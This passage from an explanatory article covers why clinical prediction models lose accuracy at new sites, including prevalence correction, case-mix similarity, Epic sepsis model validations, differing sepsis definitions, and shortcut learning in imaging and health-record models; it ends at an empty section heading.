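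The old prevalence in the formula is the prevalence in the model's training data, which here was also 50%. A language model that wasn't trained on the task has no such figure, so *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) instead uses the average of the model's predictions on a set of development examples.

The clinic can estimate the new prevalence by labelling a random sample of live messages. If 20 out of 400 are urgent, the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence is 3.3% to 7.6%, and the corrected score for the example message could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.25. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses its labelled sample more directly, by finding the single shift in log-odds that makes the average score match the observed rate. Other methods estimate the new prevalence from the model's scores alone.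 In simulations, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* found that such estimates get worse as the model becomes less well calibrated, though correcting with them was still far better than not correcting.

The correction does not fix errors already in the scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that the correction leaves an error the same size in log-odds but may make it larger or smaller as a probability. If the example message's true chance of being urgent was 90% under the old prevalence, it is now 32%, and the gap between the message's score and its true chance has grown from 10 percentage points to 15.

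### When the correction is wrong

The formula assumes that urgent messages look the same at both prevalences, and routine ones do too. This holds if the clinic created the difference in prevalence itself by picking equal numbers of urgent and routine messages at random. It fails if, for example, a second clinic has fewer urgent messages because it tells patients with chest pain to phone. The urgent messages that still arrive in writing would be less obvious, so the model would probably miss a larger share of them.

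The correction can also make correct predictions wrong. At a hypothetical hospital C, 800 patients have a 10% risk, 100 have a 50% risk and 100 have a 90% risk. Only 22% have the event, compared with 50% at hospital A, but the model's predictions are still exactly right because they already reflect the patients' lower risk. Applying the formula would lower the correct prediction of 90% to 72%.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) shows how to tell which situation applies. Many prognostic models predict an event from its causes. If those causes become rarer, the predicted risks stay correct, but the AUC changes. Many diagnostic models predict a disease from its effects, such as symptoms. If the disease becomes rarer, it still produces the same symptoms, so the AUC stays the same, but the predicted risks need correcting.

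Real models often use both causes and effects as predictors. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) develops a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg. Its predictors include causes of clots, such as recent surgery, and effects, such as a swollen calf or an abnormal D-dimer blood test. Among the 1,295 patients used to build the model, 22% had a clot. For three other groups of patients, the table compares the shift in log-odds that the formula gives with the shift that would have made the average predicted risk correct.

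| Group | Patients with a clot | Shift from the formula | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary care) | 16% | −0.39 | −0.52 |
| 2 (primary care) | 13% | −0.64 | −0.05 |
| 3 (hospital) | 23% | +0.06 | +0.64 |

The formula works fairly well for group 1. In group 2, the model had already predicted lower risks because of the patients' characteristics, and the formula would have nearly halved odds that were about right. In group 3, clots were about as common as in the original data, so the formula would have changed the predicted odds very little, but those odds were about half what they should have been.

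A simple check would have warned against using the formula in groups 2 and 3. If only the prevalence changes, the share of patients with any given characteristic cannot change by more than the prevalence does, apart from chance. Between the original data and group 2, the prevalence fell by 9 percentage points, but the share with an abnormal D-dimer test fell by 23, from 69% to 46%, so something else must have changed too. For loan defaults, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) similarly tests whether prevalence shift fits the observed errors before accepting it as the explanation.

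A change in prevalence may explain only a small part of a model's error at a new site. Chen, Li and colleagues (April 2026), in *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, built a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 580 patients and tested it on 100 patients at another centre. The AUC was 0.71 at development and 0.72 at the new centre, but the predicted risks there were much too high. Correcting the average would have taken a shift of −1.04 in log-odds. The inflammation was slightly less common at the new centre (25%, compared with 31%), but that accounts for a shift of only −0.28. The rest of the error arose because the model predicted higher risks for the new patients than for the original ones, although a smaller share of them developed the inflammation.

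Chen and colleagues suggest that adjusting the model's intercept may be enough at a new centre. That is plausible, because the calibration slope was 1.13, close to the ideal of 1. But the centre would have to fit the adjustment to its own patients' outcomes, since the prevalence formula would remove only about a quarter of the error. Without adjustment, the model was less accurate than predicting a 25% risk for every patient. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, was 0.207, while the constant prediction would have scored 0.188.

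All these figures are uncertain because only 25 of the 100 patients had inflammation. The needed shift has a standard error of roughly 0.24, so it probably lies between −1.5 and −0.6, and the model almost certainly overestimated risk. It is much less certain that the model still ranked patients as well as before, because the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.58 to 0.83.

### Measuring how similar the cases are

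A good result at a new site is stronger evidence if the new cases differ from the original ones. To measure the difference, Debray and colleagues proposed a membership model, which uses the original model's predictors and the outcome to predict whether each patient comes from the development data or the new data. If the membership model's AUC is close to 0.5, the two groups are almost indistinguishable, and the external validation is little more than a repeat of internal validation.

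For the blood-clot model, the membership AUC was 0.56 in group 1, 0.71 in group 2 and 0.68 in group 3. Group 1 therefore mainly tested whether the original result was reproducible. Groups 2 and 3 tested transportability, and in those groups the diagnostic model's own AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 and 0.85. Patients in both groups had more varied predicted risks, so some improvement was to be expected.

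Similarity also matters for calibration. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models to predict five-year recurrence at each hospital and tested them at the others. The less similar two hospitals were, the larger the average gap between predicted and observed risk. The rank correlation was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

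A model was trained on surgery-only patients at Johns Hopkins, 78% of whom had a recurrence or died within five years. Its average gap was below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where the rates were similar, but nearly 0.35 in Graz, where the rate was 38%. Someone who had tested the model only in Rotterdam and Yokohama might have thought that it worked everywhere.

These correlations reflect more than case mix because the measure of similarity also includes the outcomes. A model trained where recurrence is common will overestimate risk where it is rare, unless its predictors explain the difference. In Graz the predictors explained very little of it, since the gap in predictions was almost as large as the 40-point gap in rates. The correlations also come from only about 20 pairs of hospitals in each group, and every hospital appears in several pairs.

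A model can be well calibrated at a similar hospital and still not be useful. The model trained in Graz was well calibrated for patients in Cleveland, but it gave nearly all of them a risk between 20% and 45%. Using it to decide who should get chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone.

A single measure of similarity for a whole hospital can hide large differences among its patients. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) therefore measured similarity patient by patient in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*. They used records of 10,693 people who had an aortic valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They used leave-one-centre-out validation to test a model that predicts death within 30 days.

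They measured similarity with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar records badly, so a large reconstruction error marks a patient as unlike those in the development data. They classed a patient as dissimilar if the patient's error was larger than the errors of 90% of the development patients.

The model did worse at four of the five hospitals than in internal validation. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues reweighted the external patients to resemble the development data, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four, but much of it persisted at Hospital 5. Mortality there was still 2.8% after reweighting, compared with 3.4% in the development data, so patients with the same recorded characteristics seem to have had a lower risk of death at Hospital 5. A different mix of those characteristics cannot explain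 the remaining gap, which reflects a fault in the model's predictions for that hospital.

At all five hospitals, the model's Brier score was markedly worse for dissimilar patients. This may be partly because those patients were sicker. When deaths are rare, the Brier score gets worse as they become more common, even if every predicted risk is right. But the model's AUC also differed between similar and dissimilar patients, so the death rate's effect on the Brier score does not explain the whole difference.

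### Whether case mix excuses a poor result

Adjusting for case mix can make a model look better than it is for the patients it will be used on. Hospital B's AUC of 0.64 is due to its case mix rather than a flaw in the model, but the model still gives doctors there little help. For 800 of their 1,000 patients, it correctly predicts a 50% risk, which does not tell them whom to treat.

The 104 cardiovascular models show that a low AUC matters whatever its cause. Gulati and colleagues counted a model as potentially harmful if, at some plausible treatment threshold, using it would be worse than treating everyone or no one. Models met this criterion in 97% of validations with an AUC below 0.7 and in 65% of those with a higher one. These AUCs are not adjusted for how alike the trial patients were. The criterion is strict, because a model counts as harmful even if it fails only at a single threshold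 that no doctor would use.

For Azizmalayeri and colleagues, the right response depends on where the model will be used. The poor external result at Hospital 4 came largely from patients unlike those in the training data. They conclude that the model is still suitable for the four hospitals that supplied that data, as long as software flags unusual patients and withholds predictions for them. At Hospital 4, such patients make up a substantial share of the target population, so withholding predictions would leave many of them without a risk estimate. The developers should instead adapt the model to them.

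The benchmark is still useful for improving the model. If the observed AUC is well below the model-based AUC, refitting the coefficients on local data may help. If the two are equal, as at hospital B, refitting won't help, and the model needs new predictors that distinguish patients who now look the same. A hospital deciding whether to use the model unchanged should rely on the unadjusted results for its own patients.

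## When inputs and outcomes are defined differently

Hospitals often define recorded values and outcomes differently, although comparing their case mix assumes that the definitions match. A model's accuracy can therefore change between hospitals even if the patients are much the same. The best-documented example is a sepsis prediction model made by Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records.

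### What a recorded value means

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe setting up version 2 of the Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They had to match each of the model's inputs to a local equivalent and decide what some blanks meant. If a record had no entry for oxygen, they assumed that the patient was breathing room air. That assumption is reasonable where nurses always record extra oxygen, but it would make some very sick patients look healthier than they were at a hospital where nurses sometimes leave the field blank in an emergency.

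When a value reaches the record also matters. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Some hospitals get blood results faster than others. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the share of sepsis patients who met the definition before they had a usable score ranged from 9.8% to 30.1% across health systems.

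Some inputs record a clinician's judgement. An order for antibiotics suggests that a doctor suspects an infection, but doctors differ in how much suspicion they need before ordering them. If one hospital gives antibiotics to almost everyone with a fever and another waits for test results, the same order indicates a different risk at each hospital.

The same measurement can mean different things in different patients. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared patients with and without sepsis in nine departments of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Only lactate distinguished the two groups in all nine departments, while creatinine, a measure of kidney function, failed to do so in some. Small departments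 produce fewer significant results, so sample size may explain part of the difference. But intensive care patients often have abnormal results for other reasons, which makes any one result a weaker sign of sepsis.

### When better measurement makes predictions worse

A model's predicted risks can become less accurate at a new site because the instruments there are better. Suppose a model's only input is a rapid test for infection that is right for 80% of infected patients and 80% of uninfected ones. At the hospital that built the model, 200 of every 1,000 patients have an infection. The test is positive for 160 of them and for 160 of the 800 uninfected patients, so the model assigns a 50% risk to a positive result.

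A second hospital has the same infection rate but a better test, which is right 95% of the time. It is positive for 190 infected patients and 40 uninfected ones, so 83% of patients who test positive are infected. The model still predicts a 50% risk for them. For patients who test negative, it predicts a 6% risk, but the true risk is about 1%.

The better test improves the ranking, raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.95, but the predicted risks are now too moderate. Doctors who used the model to treat only patients with a predicted risk above 60% would treat nobody, although most patients with a positive result need treatment.

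A more sensitive test can cause the opposite error. If the new laboratory also detects traces of bacteria that would never have made the patient ill, more patients test positive and a smaller share of them are in danger. The model would then overestimate the risk to patients who test positive, and its PPV would fall.

### Accuracy as agreement with a definition

Accuracy also depends on who decides the right answer, even when the messages and the model's answers stay the same. At the message clinic, a score of 92% means that the model's answers match the labels from that clinic's nurses on 920 of 1,000 messages. Suppose nurses at a second clinic would label 100 of the 1,000 messages differently. If none of those 100 are among the model's 80 errors, its answers differ from the new labels on 180 messages, and its accuracy is 82%. If the 100 include all 80 errors, its answers differ on only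 20, and its accuracy is 98%.

Sepsis is hard to diagnose, so researchers usually identify cases in medical records with a set of rules, such as the Adult Sepsis Event from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to *The future of healthcare-associated infection surveillance* (2025), the Adult Sepsis Event finds 70% of true sepsis cases, and 70% of the cases it identifies are truly sepsis. Measured against these rules, a perfect sepsis detector would therefore appear to miss 30% of cases, and 30% of its alerts would look like false alarms.

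The CDC's rules also depend partly on treatment, because they use the care a patient receives to identify heart or lung failure. They are therefore more likely to count patients who get aggressive treatment, and two hospitals that treat the same illness differently would record different numbers of cases.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a regression model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

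Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

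In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explained the gap in accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team chose a definition closer to those of the CDC and Medicare. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or health systems.

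In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then measured how much timing matters. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, they changed only which of the model's predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
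| Before clinicians ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotics were one of the model's inputs, so a high score could simply reflect that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

Earlier predictions also have less data to draw on, which explains some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a drop of 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that less than half of the Epic model's drop came from its reliance on clinicians' actions.

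Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement that Jercich quotes. It argued that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model, and that their threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team better than ward doctors and nurses. The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That would be a benefit, but the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations to find them, or 38 for each of these patients.

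A model with a modest AUC can still help. In a randomised study published in 2022, MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, tested Epic's warnings in its emergency department. When staff could see the warnings, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

### Results from more hospitals

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. A 2023 study tested version 1 of the model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

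Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained AUCs for each of the nine hospitals, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where sepsis was most common (about 12% of patients) had the lowest AUCs, and the two where it was least common (4.0% and 4.8%) had the highest. Case mix may explain part of this, because sepsis is harder to pick out when many of the other patients are also very ill.

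Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. Three of them tested the sepsis model, at 11 sites, with a pooled AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Even the upper limit is below the range Epic reported. The confidence interval is for the average AUC, but the prediction interval for a new hospital is wider, roughly 0.52 to 0.78, based on a standard deviation of about 0.063 among the 11 AUCs. The prediction interval is only a rough guide because nine of the sites come from one study and the other two are both at Michigan.

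Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget that the review mostly covered its first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). All three sepsis studies did cover first-generation models. Epic also said that its current sepsis model has built-in features for adapting it to each site.

### A version fine-tuned at each site

In 2022, Epic released version 2, which replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees and the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. Epic also let each health system fine-tune the model on its own past patients.

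Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the health systems, they found the score threshold at which each would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
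| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were not generally too high, but they still predicted performance at individual sites poorly. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

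Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Michigan, 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth.

The 60% also excludes patients who had no usable score before they met the definition. If they count as missed, the model detected about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

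### Why a threshold chosen at one site fails at another

A hospital that copied a threshold from another system in this study could make a serious mistake. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would catch more cases at Michigan's threshold, but with more false alarms.

One reason is that the scores are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Fine-tuning also gives each health system a different model, so a score of 30 may mean different things at Michigan and Emory. Thresholds depend on the patients too. The threshold for 60% sensitivity is the score that 60% of sepsis patients reach before onset, so it will be lower where their early signs are less obvious.

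A threshold can fail even when the AUC stays the same. Suppose a model scores patient messages for urgency. At one clinic, the scores average 40 for urgent messages and 20 for routine ones, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 30 catches 84% of the urgent messages and wrongly flags 16% of the routine ones. At a second clinic, patients write shorter messages and every score is 10 points lower. The AUC is still 0.92, but the same threshold now catches only half of the urgent messages and wrongly flags 2% of the routine ones.

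Patel and colleagues give a real example from another Epic tool, which predicts which patients are nearing the end of life. At a threshold of 45, it had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% in patients with metastatic cancer. At the same threshold, it had a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 98% among people aged 65 or over in general.

A single threshold may not suit even one health system. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all patients together, but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

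### One model and three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues trained a local copy of version 2 on about 250,000 past encounters at Mass General Brigham. They then ran it on 198,494 new encounters at nine hospitals, without showing the scores to clinicians, and compared its predictions with three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC |
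|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Official reporting of hospital quality | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research and model development | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

Dutta and colleagues trained the model on Sepsis-3, but its AUC was highest for SEP-1. A likely reason is that SEP-1 puts the onset of sepsis later, which gives the model more time and data. SEP-1 also relies on abnormal vital signs and laboratory results, which are among the model's inputs.

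The model's positive predictive value (PPV) was highest for Sepsis-3. At a balanced threshold, 11.4% of flagged encounters met the Sepsis-3 definition, compared with 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for the Adult Sepsis Event. Sepsis-3 includes more than twice as many cases as SEP-1, so an alert is more likely to count as correct.

Changing the definition moved the AUC by 0.09 with the same model and patients, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between Michigan and MetroHealth, where both the patients and the fine-tuned model differed. Two hospitals that report AUCs of 0.94 and 0.85 may therefore have equally good models.

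### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. Version 2 produced a median of 93 scores per patient at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. Researchers often keep one score per patient, usually the highest before onset. They can instead judge every score by whether sepsis follows within a set number of hours.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis ten hours after arrival. The model's score rises above the alert threshold for two readings in the second hour, then stays below it. Per-patient scoring counts this as one success, because the model raised an alert before onset. Per-prediction scoring with a four-hour window counts the two high readings as false alarms, because they came too early, and the 16 low readings in the four hours before onset as misses.

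Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations in a three-hospital system near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. With the alert threshold set at a score of 25, there were 6 false alerts for each true one when counted per patient and 24 when counted per prediction.

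Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring per patient makes the model look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier alerts did not count as false. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alert.

Scoring per patient can have the opposite effect where patients stay longer. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. The first group therefore had much more time to reach a high score, which may help explain why the model's AUC fell below 0.5.

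Other studies of version 2 found a smaller gap between the two methods. Wong and colleagues found an AUC per prediction of 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour window, 0.03 to 0.07 lower than the AUC per patient at each system. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 per prediction with an eight-hour window, compared with 0.89 per patient.

The gap in the study by Tuttle and colleagues is probably larger because of how they calculated the AUC. They computed it separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they compared only patients at the same stage of their stay. The other two teams appear to have pooled predictions from all hours. Sepsis usually begins soon after arrival, so scoring patients higher early in their stay also raises a pooled AUC.

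The result per patient is more relevant if a hospital uses the model to put patients on a watch list, while the result per prediction is closer to nurses' experience if they must respond to every alert. For a four-hour warning, staff in the study by Wong and colleagues would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the alert burden, but this can also hide useful warnings. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms had silenced later alerts for patients who were about to develop sepsis.

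### How much fine-tuning helped

Comparing version 1's AUC of 0.63 in 2021 with version 2's AUC of up to 0.92 in 2026 exaggerates the improvement, because the patients and definitions also changed. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, which is a fairer comparison. Version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at all four systems.

Version 2 also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. But at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

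The locally fine-tuned version therefore ranks patients better than its predecessor, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from fine-tuning. Epic changed the model type and the outcome at the same time, and all four systems in the study had fine-tuned their copies. Tuttle and colleagues used version 2 without local fine-tuning and still found a per-patient AUC of 0.86, within the range of the fine-tuned copies. Their patients differed, and they measured organ dysfunction with a simpler score, so this does not show that fine-tuning is useless. A direct test would run fine-tuned and standard copies on the same patients.

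The four systems had different AUCs, PPVs and thresholds even with fine-tuned copies of the same model and a single definition of sepsis, so one system's results did not apply to another. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for local fine-tuning, and a hospital that follows this advice has a model that nobody else has tested. The hospital needs to measure that model's accuracy and choose a threshold using its own patients and the definition of sepsis that its staff will act on.

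## When a model relies on features of its home site

A model can also lose accuracy at a new site because it learned to predict the outcome from something peculiar to its home site, such as a scanner or an office routine. A feature is called a shortcut if it predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Testing on held-back data from the home site does not expose shortcuts, because they work there too.

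### How a shortcut passes the test

Suppose patients of the message clinic can also phone, and reception staff type up each call and add it to the inbox with the footer "taken by phone". Worried patients tend to phone, so the footer appears on 400 of the 500 urgent test messages and 50 of the 500 routine ones. A rule that flagged messages as urgent based only on the footer would be right on 850 of the 1,000.

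Training adjusts the model's parameters in whatever way reduces errors on the training messages, so the model will probably learn to rely on the footer. The held-back messages come from the same inbox and have the footer just as often, so relying on it also raises the test score. At a second clinic that doesn't use the footer, the same rule would flag nothing and miss every urgent message. The footer does predict urgency at the first clinic, so this is not overfitting.

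### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They used 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A neural network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-back images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

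The high internal score came largely from a difference in prevalence. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, partly because the Mount Sinai labels counted cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network can easily learn to tell the two sources apart. Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals. Metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify its source.

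Identifying the hospital does not help a model rank patients within it. The pneumonia model's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its performance within either home hospital. The combined score overstated how well the model could detect pneumonia at any one hospital.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column shows the AUC achievable by predicting pneumonia only from which hospital each image came from.

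| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The internal AUC clearly rises as the hospitals become more different. The AUC in Indiana seems to fall, which would mean that the shortcut also led the model to rely less on real signs of pneumonia. The fall is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

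### Hip fractures and the scanner

Shortcuts also occur within a single health system. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 17,587 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai's hospitals and clinics. To find out what its score depended on, they built several test sets from the same held-back data. They paired each fracture image with the most similar non-fracture image, judged on certain recorded variables.

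| Variables matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Patient variables and hospital process variables, such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was hardly better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The hospital process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89. Another model identified the scanner from the image perfectly.

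The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 may not be a fault, because a recent fall is a good reason to expect a fracture at any hospital. The model's design also made it likely to rely on the scanner. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the images to 299 × 299 pixels and reduced each to ten numbers, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. The training set contained only 572 fracture images.

They also re-tested a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model had twice as many training images and zoomed in on the hip joint at high resolution. The test was less strict because fewer variables were available for matching, but the result suggests that better data and design can reduce a model's dependence on shortcuts.

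### Newer imaging models

*Foundation models* in pathology learn from large collections of tissue images before developers adapt them to particular tasks, but this pretraining has not removed the problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of these models and found that all strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. When classifiers built on them got the cancer type wrong, the errors could be traced to images of other cancer types from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later evaluation of 20 such models found none fully robust. Correcting for differences in staining and between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy.

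But *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information to make predictions. Comparing the same tissue under different conditions gives stronger evidence of reliance. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (February 2026) compared scans of 112 sarcomas and similar-looking tumours, each scanned on three machines. Classifiers built on four of the models became noticeably less accurate when the training and test slides came from different scanners, while those built on TITAN and UNI-v2 remained accurate.

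A model that performs similarly across scanners may still do worse at another hospital. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer*, from July 2025, reports AUCs between 0.870 and 0.884 on three scanners at one health system. The AUC was 0.870 across all slides from outside that system, but 0.772 and 0.808 at two of the outside centres. Those centres supplied only 95 and 76 slides, so chance may explain part of the gap.

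### When staff decide to measure

In health records, shortcuts often come from the behaviour of staff. Hospitals usually draw blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explained in 2024 that a test at 3 a.m. suggests someone was worried about the patient. A model can therefore learn about a patient from the time of a test without using its result, much as the first Epic sepsis model could learn from antibiotic orders.

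In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to measure how well laboratory test orders predict survival. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, merely having an order for the test was associated with the odds of surviving three years. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

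In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tested whether such patterns transfer. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients at one Boston hospital, adding more kinds of information at each step. The models predicted death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care.

| Information used | AUC for later patients at the same hospital | AUC at 204 other hospitals |
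|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus how measurements changed | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus when and how often staff took them | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Changes in the patient's condition were informative at every hospital, but observation patterns gave no clear benefit at the other hospitals. They did little harm to average performance there but made the model more fragile. Pike compared removing the last 12 hours of measurements with removing the same number at random. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, rose by 0.032 for the model with observation patterns and by 0.007 for the one without.

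Observation patterns can still be useful outside the hospital where a model learned them. When Pike trained models on many hospitals, the patterns improved predictions at hospitals left out of training and at the Boston hospital. The improvement held with a training set of only 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals may matter more than the number of patients. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the databases also differ in other ways.

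### Models that tie on the internal test

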